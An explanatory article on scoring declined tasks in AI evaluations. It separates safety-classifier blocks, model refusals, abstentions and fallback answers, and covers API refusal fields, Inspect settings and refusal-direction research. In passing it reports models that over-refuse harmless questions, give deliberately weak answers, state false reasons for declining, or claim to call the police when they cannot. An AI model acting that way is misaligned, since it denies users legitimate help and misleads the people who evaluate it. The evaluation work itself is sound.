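# Counting declined tasks separately in AI evaluations: safety refusals and lack of competence

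## What it means for an AI system to decline a task

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a set of tasks and counts how many it completes correctly. A task is declined when the system makes no real attempt at it, whether a safety filter stops the request before the model can answer or the model writes that it won't help or doesn't know. Whoever adds up the score has to decide how to score a declined task, and can easily make that decision by accident by leaving the testing software on its default settings.

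### Scores and denominators

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks that testers can give to many systems to compare them. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines a task as "a single test with defined inputs and success criteria". A task might be a multiple-choice chemistry question or a faulty program to repair. A grader then marks the result. For the chemistry question, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare a letter with an answer key. For the program, it is usually a set of software tests, and for an essay, it may be a second language model with a marking guide, or a person. A run is one pass of a system through the benchmark. Model outputs vary between attempts, so testers often have the system attempt each task several times within a run. Anthropic's engineers call each attempt a trial.

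The usual headline number is the pass rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of tasks. It depends on what the tester counts as a success and which tasks the tester includes in the total. For example, an agent (a model that works through a task in steps with the help of tools) that succeeds on three trials out of four has a pass rate of 75%. If the tester instead requires three successes in a row before a task counts as passed, the same agent's pass rate drops to about 42%, because 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42. Anthropic's engineers recommend the stricter count for products whose customers expect the right result every time.

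A system's score depends on whether declined tasks count in the denominator. Suppose a system answers 60 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its score on all tasks is 60%, its score on attempted tasks is 75% (60 of 80), and its attempt rate, the share of questions it tried, is 80%. Both scores are correct, but a system that tried every question and got 40 wrong would also score 60% on all tasks, and the 75% doesn't show that this system declined a fifth of the questions.

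### What evaluators actually test

Leaderboards list scores under the names of models, which is slightly inaccurate because the scores usually come from deployed systems. A bare model is a trained network that turns input text into output text, and people outside the company that made it can rarely use it on its own. They use a deployed system, which consists of the model, the safety filters around it, the settings, and a harness, which is the software that gives tasks to the model, runs its tools and records the results. Anthropic's engineers say that a test of an agent is a test of the harness and the model together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, says in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that the model's reasoning effort and the company that hosts it also affect results.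 Its guidance tells evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off, and to justify the choice.

Two AI products can differ only in their safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has the safeguards lifted in some areas. Fable 5 has filters that, according to Anthropic, kept it from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks. Anyone who ran those tasks on both products and treated the results as measures of the underlying model would rate the same model as excellent at hacking on Mythos 5 and useless at it on Fable 5.

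Careful testers include a system's settings when they name it. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, described the system it tested as Claude Fable 5 with adaptive reasoning at maximum effort and "Opus 4.8 as fallback model". A fallback model, usually a weaker one, answers blocked requests in place of the main model. Readers can therefore tell from the label that some of the answers behind the score came from Claude Opus 4.8.

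The refusal rate also depends on the harness. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, ran Fable 5.1, a later version, through the same benchmark in two harnesses. The system refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. With a different model, Claude Opus 5, Claude Code produced more refusals than Pi on most of the company's benchmarks. So a tester can't assume that one harness is always more permissive and correct for that. The gap probably arises because each harness adds its own instructions and tool descriptions to the task, and the filters examine that text too.

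### How a safety classifier works

Most of these filters are safety classifiers. A safety classifier is a separate AI system, usually smaller than the model it guards, that sorts text into allowed and disallowed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company makes one. Staff write rules that separate content to block from content to allow, produce training examples from the rules, train the classifier on the examples, and check how it behaves.

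The classifier checks both what the model reads and what it writes. The first check covers the request and everything else the model would read to answer it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, that includes stored memory, files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. If the classifier flags any of this material at the start, the model produces no answer. Otherwise, the model begins to write, and the classifier can still stop it partway through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells software developers to treat a partial answer as incomplete and discard it. After a block, the user gets either a refusal or, if the fallback is on, an answer from the other model.

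Designs differ between models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that Anthropic uses two stages for Claude Opus 5. On every request, a small probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. Anything the probe flags goes to a second model trained to judge the input and the output. This presumably saves money, since the expensive second model processes only a small part of the traffic.

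No classifier is perfect, and in biology it is not obvious which requests one should block. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. A request for help with that work looks much like a request for help with a weapon. The company therefore chose a wide safety margin, so the classifier also blocks requests that are very likely harmless but resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it reasoned that it would otherwise have to delay the whole model for weeks or months. It retrained the classifier in August 2026, and in its own tests about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model. An evaluator who ran the same everyday health questions in June and September could have got quite different scores under one product name, even though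 the model had not changed.

### Two kinds of zero

A safety refusal is a declined task whose cause is a rule against harmful or forbidden help. Suppose a student asks Fable 5, in the week of its launch, what happens to the chromosomes when a cell divides. Any school textbook has the answer, but the classifier blocks the question because it is about biology. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) points out that a model can also write a safety refusal itself, with no classifier involved. An abstention is a declined task where the system says that it lacks the knowledge, skill or tools to do it reliably. For example, a chatbot asked for the day in 1874 on which a small-town railway station opened might reply that it doesn't know the date.

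A benchmark grader that can only mark answers right or wrong against a key would give both questions zero, the same score as a confident wrong answer. The blocked question returns an empty response and the railway question returns a sentence with no date, so neither matches the key. Common testing tools behave this way by default. One widely used tool is Inspect, published by the UK's AI Security Institute. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a page of the Inspect manual, warns that by default a refusal goes on to scoring and typically gets a zero that is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". A harness that watches only for errors will also miss a block from Anthropic's service, which returns it as a normal, successful response with a marker in one field.

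A score of zero is ambiguous even without safety filters. Anthropic's engineers advise that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the most likely explanation is a broken task. They cite tasks that asked for a program without saying where to save it, although the grader checked only one location. A zero can also mean that the model declined the task, either for safety reasons or because it lacked the competence, and these two reasons imply different things about its abilities.

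The zero for the chromosome question shows what the developer lets the public product do with that subject, and next to nothing about whether the model knows how cells divide. If anything, blocked biology questions suggest that the model is good at biology. Anthropic put strong filters on the subject because its own assessments had found that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

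The zero on the railway station question is evidence about what the model knows, though it is imperfect because a cautious model may decline a question it would have guessed correctly. A practical way to distinguish the two kinds of zero is to ask what would turn each into a success. For the chromosome question, lifting the filter would be enough, with no change to the model. Changing permissions would not help with the station's opening date, which requires more knowledge or a search tool.

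The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines refusals as cases where models decline tasks "due to safeguards". This excludes responses such as "I don't know", but in everyday use people call both refusals.

### Three questions that a score can answer

How a declined task should count depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The Network's guidance puts defining that purpose first, before choosing a benchmark, because it shapes how evaluators score and report the results. Three purposes matter most for declined tasks, and the same blocked request can count as missing data, a failure or a success depending on which one the evaluator has.

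A researcher tracking AI progress wants to know what a model can do. A blocked task is a missing observation, because it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. The evaluator can try to fill the gap by getting access to a version without the filters, or by rewording prompts, which the Network mentions as a way to reduce refusals when the aim is to find the upper limit of a model's ability. But the evaluator should count an abstention, because it gives information about ability, and leaving it out would make the model look more capable than it is.

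Someone deciding whether to pay for the product cares instead about what a user receives. For this purpose, the blocked task counts fully as a failure, because the user got no answer and it makes little difference to them that the model might have known it. If the fallback is on, the weaker model's answer counts too, because the user received it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this a "practical" evaluation, as opposed to a "pure" one meant to isolate the model, and argues that evaluators now most need to capture the practical number.

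The mix of tasks in a benchmark differs from what users ask for. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts sessions and the other counts tasks. A benchmark full of graduate biology will overstate how often the safeguards trigger for an office worker who never asks about biology, and understate it for a biologist who asks about nothing else.

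When a test measures whether a system behaves safely, a block can be the result the tester wants. Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Fable 5 with the fallback switched off, so that the filters simply blocked, and it wanted to see no progress on any task. But refusals aren't good in themselves. TAIRC's *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* opens by pointing out that a model that refuses every request can get a perfect score on a badly designed safety test, while also turning away people who ask about public records or want help with fiction. A safety score therefore has to include harmless requests, such as the blocked question about chromosomes, and count refusals of them against the system.

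The rule for counting refusals can change a model's score substantially. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI scored Fable at 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure.

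## Sorting declined tasks by cause

Vals AI could report two scores for Fable 5 only because it knew which questions the system had refused. An evaluator who sees only zeros can't recalculate a score under a different rule, so each task needs an outcome label before anyone adds up the results.

### Event, cause and verdict

The word "refusal" can combine an event, a cause and a verdict. The event is that the system made no real attempt at the task. The cause is whatever stopped it, such as a filter or a gap in its knowledge. The verdict is whether declining was right. When Fable 5 blocked the question about chromosomes, the event was a declined task, the cause was a classifier, and the verdict is that the block was a mistake, because the question was harmless. A block on a request for help with growing a dangerous pathogen has the same event and cause but the opposite verdict. If an evaluator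 logs the chromosome question only as an "over-refusal", without recording the event and cause separately, a colleague who disagrees about which requests should be declined would have to read every response again.

*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) separates whether a model refused from whether it should have. One function takes the developer's instructions, the request and the response, and returns 1 if the response is a refusal. Another takes only the instructions and the request, and predicts whether a refusal should occur. The paper covers how to detect and classify refusals, but not which requests should be refused, because that varies with law, culture and personal views. TAIRC recommends that evaluators write down the expected kind of response for each task before scoring, so that they can judge whether a refusal was appropriate by comparing the response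 with what they expected.

Von Recum and colleagues sort refusals into 16 categories under two headings. "Should not" covers reasons such as law, privacy and explicit content, and "cannot" covers reasons such as missing skills or information. The "should not" heading also includes refusals that follow from a developer's own instructions. For example, a shop's chatbot that may discuss only the shop's products will decline a history question. This counts as a model refusal even though the question is harmless, because a rule forbids the chatbot from answering. Institutional deferral, TAIRC's term for declining because a human official has to make the decision, counts as a model refusal for the same reason.

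### Nine outcome labels

The labels below cover what can happen to a task in a test run.

| Label | Definition | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The system under test meets the success criteria | The grader passes the response | It gives the right opening date for a railway station |
| Wrong | The system attempts the task and fails the criteria | The grader fails a real attempt | It gives the wrong date |
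| Classifier block | A filter around the model stops the request or the answer | The service reports a block | Fable 5 returns nothing to the chromosome question |
| Model refusal | The model declines because of a rule | It would try if someone lifted the rule | It won't help to find a neighbour's phone number |
| Abstention | The system says it lacks the knowledge, skill or tools | It would try if it had them | It says it doesn't know the station's opening date |
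| Task impossible or underspecified | The system declines a task that nobody could complete as written | An expert with full access would also stop or ask | Someone asks it to fix a program but doesn't include the code |
| Technical failure | A fault in the network, harness or a tool ends the attempt | The log shows the fault | The test machine crashes before the agent's first command |
| Answered by a fallback model | Another model answers after a block | The response names a different model | Opus 4.8 answers a biology question sent to Fable 5 |
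| Partial compliance | The system delivers part of the output and holds back the rest | Some of the requested output is there, and the gap follows a rule | It lists lock-picking tools but leaves out the steps |

It helps to check for technical failures first, then for blocks and fallbacks, which the service's response usually shows, and to read the text last. A fallback answer needs a second entry recording whether it was correct. Otherwise, a correct answer from Opus 4.8 is counted among Fable 5's successes, and nobody can separate it later.

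The label for impossible tasks depends on the task as much as on the response. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, give the example "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" More than one film has that name, so the question has no single answer until someone adds "2006". A system that asks which film the user means has declined an underspecified task. A system that picks one without comment has made an attempt, and the grader should mark it against the answers the benchmark accepts.

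A hosted model may return a one-line refusal with no marker, and the evaluator may have no way to test it further. In that case, it is most accurate to record the cause as unknown. A large number of such entries is itself worth publishing.

### Two counterfactual tests

Crash logs and block markers show some causes directly. Telling a model refusal from an abstention is harder, since both arrive as ordinary text. Evaluators can check whether the system would attempt the task if someone lifted the rule against it (the permission test) or if it had the missing knowledge or tool (the supply test).

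| Attempts it with permission alone? | Attempts it with knowledge or tools alone? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Safety refusal |
| No | Yes | Abstention |
| Yes | Yes | A rule that applies only when the system is unsure |
| No | No | Two obstacles at once, or an impossible task |

The clearest way to test whether a model declined a task because of its safeguards is to run the same model without them, as a comparison of Mythos 5 with Fable 5 would, but few evaluators have the access to do this. An easier test is to state in the prompt that the user has authorisation, though a refusal then proves little because the model may not believe the claim. An evaluator can also replace the sensitive target with a harmless one and keep the rest of the request the same. If the system explains how to find a library's phone number but not a neighbour's, it evidently knows how people look up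 phone numbers. This shows that the system can do tasks of that form, but not that it could have done the one it declined.

For the supply test, the evaluator attaches a document, turns on web search or adds the missing tool. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, gives a formal version for measuring performance. It defines a model's capability on a task X as

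Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a)),

which is the probability of success when the tester sets the task's prerequisites, A, to the state a. The tester can leave the prerequisites alone ("natural capability"), supply correct ones ("intrinsic capability") or supply false ones ("resilience capability"). Suppose a model has to read a number from a chart and then work out a percentage. If it succeeds 30% of the time unaided and 90% of the time when the tester gives it the number, most of its failures come from reading the chart. For declined tasks, the evaluator can compare attempt rates in the same way.

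Both tests change the prompt, which can alter a system's behaviour for unrelated reasons. An attached file, for instance, can itself trigger a classifier. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) has a good design for catching such side effects. It keeps an image and a harmless question fixed and varies only the instruction. One condition has no instruction. The other six tell the model to refuse when the image lacks evidence, to refuse only harmful requests, or, more generally, to refuse questions that it shouldn't answer, with each instruction placed either before or after the question. Since the question is harmless, any safety refusal under the instruction about harm is a side effect of that instruction, which the paper calls "policy spillover". An evaluator who adds a sentence about authorisation to a prompt could add the same sentence to some harmless tasks and check whether the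 system's behaviour changes.

### When both tests say yes, or both say no

Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum dose of a rare drug for an infant, and the model declines because it isn't sure of the figure and its rules tell it not to guess at doses. It would answer if it had the official leaflet, and it would also answer, by guessing, if the rule were lifted. Either change produces an answer, so neither the rule nor the lack of knowledge is the whole cause. To classify the task, an evaluator can lift the rule without supplying the leaflet and grade the answer. If the answer is correct, the model had the ability and the task belongs with the safety refusals. If it's wrong, the model lacked the knowledge, and "abstention" is the better label. The evaluator should repeat the trial, since one correct answer could be a lucky guess.

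In the opposite case, described by von Recum and colleagues, a user asks a text-only model for an explicit picture. The model can't draw, and a rule forbids the picture. It would make an attempt only if it had both a drawing tool and permission, which distinguishes this case from an impossible task. Von Recum and colleagues concluded from such examples that no intuitive set of categories can be mutually exclusive, and they let one refusal carry several labels.

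A log should record every cause that applies to a declined task, but a score needs totals that count each task once. An evaluator can meet both needs by naming one cause as primary, using a rule chosen before the run. In a test of ability, the text-only model's response to the task involving a picture should count as an abstention, because the model could not have done the task even without the safeguard. In a test of safety, the same response may count as a refusal.

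### Deliberately weak answers

A system can also avoid a task without declining it openly. When asked for a detailed protocol, it may write one general sentence about the importance of good laboratory practice. A grader marks this wrong, and the log shows a failed attempt even though the system did not attempt the task.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, have a useful rule for such responses. The first of their taxonomy's three layers, Layer 0, records only what the response does: full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance. Coders check whether the response contains a recognisable part of the output that the user asked for. They ignore whether it is useful in some other way, and whether it sounds like a refusal, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then help, or agree and then don't help. By this rule, the sentence about good laboratory practice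 is non-compliance, and the evaluator can then look for its cause. A protocol with two of its five steps missing is partial compliance.

The rule doesn't show whether a weak answer was deliberate, since a model that knows little about the subject might write the same sentence. The best available check is to substitute a harmless subject. A system that writes a full protocol for a safe protein but one sentence for a toxin is holding something back. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses matched sets of biology prompts of this kind and reports that nine of 18 leading models hedged but partly helped on the riskiest ones. Some evasions are long and fluent. In an example from *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025), a Qwen model answers a politically sensitive question with several sentences praising government policy and no refusal phrase.

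### Missing tools and access rights

A system that lacks the tool for a task may claim to have done it instead of saying it can't. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) describes models in service roles, such as an assistant at a facility, that tell a user in trouble "I'll contact the police" even though the models can only produce text. The models didn't refuse in any of the study's conditions. The paper suggests that the model infers its abilities from its role, since a real assistant at such a place could make the call. In an evaluation, such a claim is a wrong answer, and the evaluator can catch it only by checking whether the action took place.

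A model can lack "permission" to delete a user's project because it has a rule against doing so or because the user's account lacks the right to delete it. Only the rule makes declining a safety refusal. When a right or tool is missing, the label depends on why. If the benchmark's author left it out on purpose, the task is impossible and the system should report that. If the evaluator forgot to switch it on, the result is a technical failure. If the product doesn't have the tool, a system that says so has abstained.

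Some benchmarks require the system to name the obstacle. ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* describes how WebArena-Verified, a benchmark in which agents operate websites, scores tasks that can't be done. The original version accepted a catch-all "N/A", so an agent could give up after a brief look and still earn the point. The new version requires a specific status. An agent that finds no invoices for the requested months should return NOT_FOUND_ERROR, and one whose user lacks the administrator role should return PERMISSION_DENIED_ERROR. The status must match the expected one exactly, and the agent's written explanation doesn't affect the score. A blind guess among the five possible codes would succeed about one time in five.

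This makes giving up early less rewarding, but it also fails some agents that were right to stop but chose the wrong code, which may happen often. *RefusalBench* (2025), an unrelated benchmark that shares its name with the biology one, also uses specific codes. For example, the right response to a question about where someone is buried is REFUSE_FALSE_PREMISE if she is alive according to the accompanying text. TAIRC reports that in its tests of more than 30 models, noticing a problem and naming its type were separable abilities, and accuracy fell below 50% on tasks with several documents. It would therefore be better to record separately whether the agent was right to stop and whether it gave the right reason.

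None of the five codes that ServiceNow lists is meant for safety refusals. The closest is ACTION_NOT_ALLOWED_ERROR, and the example given for it is a page that the website has disabled for the user's role. An agent that declined on policy grounds might well choose that code, which on some tasks would match the expected status by accident.

### Stated reasons

A quick way to sort refusals is by their stated reason. Li and colleagues did this in the second layer of their taxonomy, after sending 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. They found four types. Policy-based refusals cite the system's own rules ("My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that"), and ethics-based refusals describe the request itself as wrong. Capacity-based refusals claim an inability, and bare refusals give no reason. The remaining layer describes style, such as apologies and offers of other help.

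Two people independently coded 100 responses and agreed on every action and every reason. The language model that labelled the full set matched the agreed human label for the reason in 72 of 77 refusals. This high agreement concerns the reasons given in the responses and isn't evidence about what caused the refusals.

Of the refusals, 70% cited ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited policy and 1% cited capacity. Every prompt was harmful, so the real cause was almost certainly a rule or safety training in nearly all of these cases. A keyword search for "policy" or "guidelines" would have found few of them, and sorting by stated reason would have left almost a quarter unclassified. The reasons varied widely between models, with GPT-4o giving none in 92% of its refusals and Claude Opus 4.6 giving an ethical one in 92%. In another 2% of all cases, a safety filter blocked the request and there was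 no text to code, so Li and colleagues excluded these from the taxonomy.

The common phrase "I'm not able to help with that" is especially misleading because it sounds like an admission of inability but usually isn't one. Li and colleagues treat "I cannot fulfill this request" as a bare refusal unless a real reason appears elsewhere, and they tell coders to disregard openings like "As an AI language model". If a response gives several reasons, coders label it by the one closest to the refusal phrase. These rules are sensible for classifying text, but the last is a convention, and the real reason may well appear elsewhere.

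A model can also give a false reason for declining. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) examines a model that declined questions on subjects sensitive to its provider, although it showed the relevant ability elsewhere. The paper finds that paraphrased questions drew similar refusals, which suggests that a keyword filter was not the cause. It also concludes that a lack of information can't be the whole explanation. The argument is suggestive but indirect, since a model can know a lot about one subject and little about a related one. A more direct test would be to put the facts in the prompt and see whether the model still claims not to know them.

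### Shared machinery behind both kinds

Some evidence from inside models suggests that wording is a poor guide to cause. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In one set, the user asks how to find a phone number for a character in a novel, a named person in the user's apartment building, the Library of Congress, or the building's management office. A model should decline to give the character's number because it doesn't exist and the neighbour's because it is private. It should answer the other two questions, which are controls.

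The team ran these questions through three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) and a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal. They recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, just before the model began to answer. For knowledge refusals and safety refusals separately, they subtracted the average activations for the controls from those for the declined questions. The result is a direction that represents how the model's internal state shifts when it is about to decline. They then compared the two directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At the layer where the directions were most similar, the cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models.

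Son and colleagues also report that each direction, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between the two. This follows mathematically from the cosine between the directions, so it adds no further support. For a cosine of 0.70, the component is √((1 + 0.70)/2) ≈ 0.92.

Their other main measure uses probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict something from a model's activations. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls also separated knowledge refusals from theirs with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86, about the same as on safety refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals reached only 0.58 to 0.63 on safety refusals, where guessing would give 0.50. So the signal that marks a safety refusal is mostly present in knowledge refusals too, but knowledge refusals also have a signal of their own. An evaluator who used the safety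 probe to find safety refusals would therefore pick up most of the knowledge refusals as well.

The two kinds of refusal separate sharply only in the last layers. In those layers, the shared direction promotes words like "sorry" and "regret", and the difference between the two directions separates words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues therefore describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the decision to decline comes before the grounds for it. In one of their examples, adding the knowledge-specific part of the direction to the activations made the model's reply focus more on uncertainty, and adding the safety-specific part made it focus more on safety. If the stated grounds can change while the question stays the same, they are weak evidence of why the model declined.

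Itai and colleagues studied ambiguous questions alongside knowledge limits and safety, mainly in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They also found overlap, but much less of it. The cosine was 0.19 between the knowledge and safety directions, 0.16 between knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 between safety and ambiguity. These values are small but larger than chance would explain, since random directions in a model of this size typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero.

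Differences in method may account for much of the gap between 0.19 and 0.70. Son and colleagues compared the directions at the layer where they agreed best, while Itai and colleagues took each direction from the layer where it had the most effect on behaviour. Son and colleagues also matched their knowledge and safety questions to each other by topic and wording, whereas Itai and colleagues drew theirs from separate datasets. Close matching removes some distortions but can introduce others. In the phone number example, both controls replace a person with an institution, so part of the shared direction could reflect that change rather than refusal. It is therefore still unclear how much the mechanisms behind the two kinds of refusal overlap.

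Both studies tested small open models on single questions, without long conversations or tools, and neither could examine a separate classifier like the one around Fable 5. Son and colleagues repeated their main measurements on two newer models, the larger with 12 billion parameters, and got similar results. They kept only questions on which all six models behaved as intended, which leaves out the borderline cases that evaluators find hardest. In both studies, the knowledge questions are mostly about people and things that don't exist. Asking for a fictional character's phone number is closer to setting an impossible task than to asking for a real fact that the model can't supply, such as the opening date of a small railway station.

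The overlap also limits one way of running the permission test. With an open model, a researcher can subtract the safety direction from the activations and see whether the model now attempts the task. Itai and colleagues did this to Qwen3-4B and asked who played Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. The model made up an actress named Emily Lacey. Before the change, it had been correctly unsure, because the team wrote its knowledge questions by replacing a real name with an invented one.

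## Detecting and logging the cause during a run

Most evaluators can't examine a model's activations, so they have to use what the provider's service returns and what the harness saves to infer why a system declined a task. They can rarely recover this information later. It makes sense to read the machine-readable signals first, because they take little effort to check and are mostly unambiguous, and then to classify the text of the responses that carry no signal.

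### The refusal signal in Anthropic's API

When a classifier blocks a request to a hosted model, Anthropic's API returns HTTP status 200, the web's standard code for success. The block appears in the `stop_reason` field, which gives the reason the output ended and in this case contains `refusal`.

A second field, `stop_details`, gives the category of the refusal, which can be `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` (help with developing competing AI models), `reasoning_extraction` (asking the model to write out its internal reasoning) or `general_harms` (other areas of the usage policy). The category can also be null, which is a normal and permanent value for refusals that fit no named category. Code that detects refusals only by their category will miss these. Code that searches the accompanying explanation for keywords may break, because Anthropic doesn't keep the wording stable.

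Monitoring software usually raises an alarm when the share of error codes rises, but these refusals don't count as errors. In a batch job, the API lists a refused request as "succeeded". A harness could run 1,000 tasks, have 200 blocked and report no errors. The bill is not a reliable clue either. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the company resumed charging on 24 September 2026 for refusals in three of the categories, including `bio`, that arrive before any output.

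Evaluators can cause some refusals. Benchmark prompts often tell a model to write its reasoning in a marked section before the answer, which Anthropic lists as a common trigger for `reasoning_extraction` refusals. The refusal then comes from the test's format, even if the task is harmless, so the evaluator should change the prompt.

Bricken and colleagues explain that classifier blocks and model refusals can both have the stop reason `refusal`, and that the category shows which classifier was responsible. A refusal with a category is therefore a classifier block, but if the category is null, the cause is unknown. A model can also decline in ordinary text with a normal stop reason, which can be detected only from the text.

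The same block can look different depending on which interface the evaluator uses. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the consumer apps automatically fall back to an Opus model and tell the user. The API returns a refusal unless the developer has turned on the fallback. Some other Claude interfaces always use the fallback and don't let the developer turn it off.

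### What Inspect does with a refusal

The testing tool Inspect renames this stop reason `content_filter`. By default, Inspect sends refused tasks on to scoring, but UK AISI documents several settings that change this.

| Setting | What happens after a block | What the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The agent stops and the grader marks whatever exists | Usually a zero |
| `retry_refusals` | The agent tries again, up to a set number of times | A normal score if a retry succeeds |
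| `fail_on_refusal` | The task ends in an error | A message with the model, its role and the refusal category |
| `fallback_models` | Another model answers | A score and a record of both models |

The setting `fail_on_refusal` separates refusals from wrong answers most clearly, but Inspect normally stops an evaluation at its first error, so with this setting alone a run ends at the first blocked question. Adding `--no-fail-on-error` makes Inspect record the error and continue. A task that ends in an error normally has no score, so it drops out of the denominator unless the evaluator puts it back. Some agent harnesses also catch every error raised during their model calls, and can suppress the refusal error too.

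The setting also applies to a model that grades the answers, because a grader can refuse too. A classifier around the grader might block a good biology answer from the system under test. An evaluator can exempt the grader from the setting, but should still log its refusals as technical failures, since they aren't evidence about the system under test.

When `fallback_models` is set, Inspect records the requested model, the model that answered and the number of requests affected. The setting works only on Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, and in batch jobs, Inspect prints a warning and ignores it. The same command can therefore produce answers from Opus on one platform and refusals on another.

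The version of Inspect can also affect how refusals are reported. UK AISI's *Changelog* shows that version 0.3.281, released on 15 October 2026, fixed the reporting of refusals from Grok and Muse models reached through LiteLLM, a program that relays requests to many providers. In earlier versions, such a refusal presumably looked like an ordinary response.

### Partial answers, retries and sticky routing

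When a classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, Anthropic's API keeps the partial text and the fallback model continues from it, so the answer contains text from two models. A harness that reads the model's name at the start of the stream will credit the whole answer to Fable 5, because the API sends that name before the block. Without streaming, the API drops the partial text and the fallback model starts the answer over.

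Retrying a refused request on the same model usually produces another refusal, since the flagged material is still in the conversation. If a retry does succeed, the task gets a normal score, and the results omit the earlier refusal unless the harness logs every attempt. Falling back to a second model can fail for reasons unrelated to safety. If that model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the API skips it and returns the original refusal, so a run at a busy hour may show more refusals than the same run at a quiet one.

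Sticky routing is easier to miss. Once a conversation has fallen back to another model, the API keeps a record for about an hour of which model answered, and sends later requests in the conversation straight to it. No classifier blocks these later turns, so they contain neither a refusal nor the marker that normally shows a change of model. If a classifier blocks a ten-step task at step three, a search for markers finds only one, even though Opus 4.8 did the last eight steps.

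The `usage.iterations` list has an entry for every model call behind a response. On a sticky turn, it contains an entry of type `fallback_message` and none for the requested model. The Inspect framework records these turns as fallbacks with an empty chain of handoffs. In June 2026, Anthropic applied sticky routing only to non-streaming requests, but it now applies it to streaming requests too, so code from that summer may need an update.

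Sticky routing could also affect repeated trials. The API identifies a conversation by a hash of its earlier text. If a second trial of a task begins with exactly the same text within the hour, it might match the record and go straight to Opus, so the trials would not be independent. An evaluator can check for this by looking for sticky turns at the first step of a trial.

Anthropic and UK AISI give conflicting accounts of whether the API reports the refusal category after a fallback. According to UK AISI's manual, it doesn't when another model answers. This matches Anthropic's June 2026 format, where the marker for a change of model named only the two models. The current format adds a `trigger` field containing the category, so Anthropic's account is now correct. Inspect's release notes from 9 to 31 October 2026 list no corresponding change. An evaluator who needs the categories should save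 the raw responses and read the `trigger` field there. Sticky turns have no marker, so the evaluator has to take their category from the turn where the block happened.

### Classifying text that carries no signal

The simplest way to find refusals in ordinary text is to search for phrases such as "I can't help with". This is fast and always gives the same result. But it misses evasions that contain no refusal phrase, such as the Qwen model's praise of government policy, and it can wrongly flag a story in which a character says "I can't help you". A judge model is a language model that reads the request and the response and decides whether the response is a refusal. It should handle both cases better, but its errors are harder to predict.

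In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (September 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues found one such error. They sent four small open models requests disguised with lookalike characters and other encodings. Some responses only repeated the disguised text, and the judge scored these as refusals. The mistake is understandable because the models hadn't complied, but they may have repeated the text because they couldn't read it. In that case, the log records a lack of competence as a safety refusal.

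Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by recalculating each result without the responses that echoed the prompt. They withheld a result if this changed it by more than half the width of its 95% confidence interval. The echo detector also made mistakes: in a condition with undisguised text, it flagged 38% of one model's responses because it couldn't distinguish an answer that quotes the question from one that only repeats it.

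Another of the twelve defects their paper lists is common in ordinary logs. The software stored "false" both when a model had failed to decode a prompt and when it couldn't determine whether the model had decoded it. The team now uses a third value for "not measured". Six of the twelve defects made the models look safer than they were. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is no coincidence, because a broken safety test shows no successful attacks by default, and nobody looks for a bug when the results are good.

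Every text detector therefore needs a check against human labels. Suppose a judge model reads 1,000 responses and flags 200 as refusals. People who can't see its verdicts then label 100 of the flagged responses and 100 of the others. They find that 90 of the flagged ones are real refusals, and that the judge missed five refusals among the others. The estimated total is

200 × 0.90 + 800 × 0.05 = 180 + 40 = 220.

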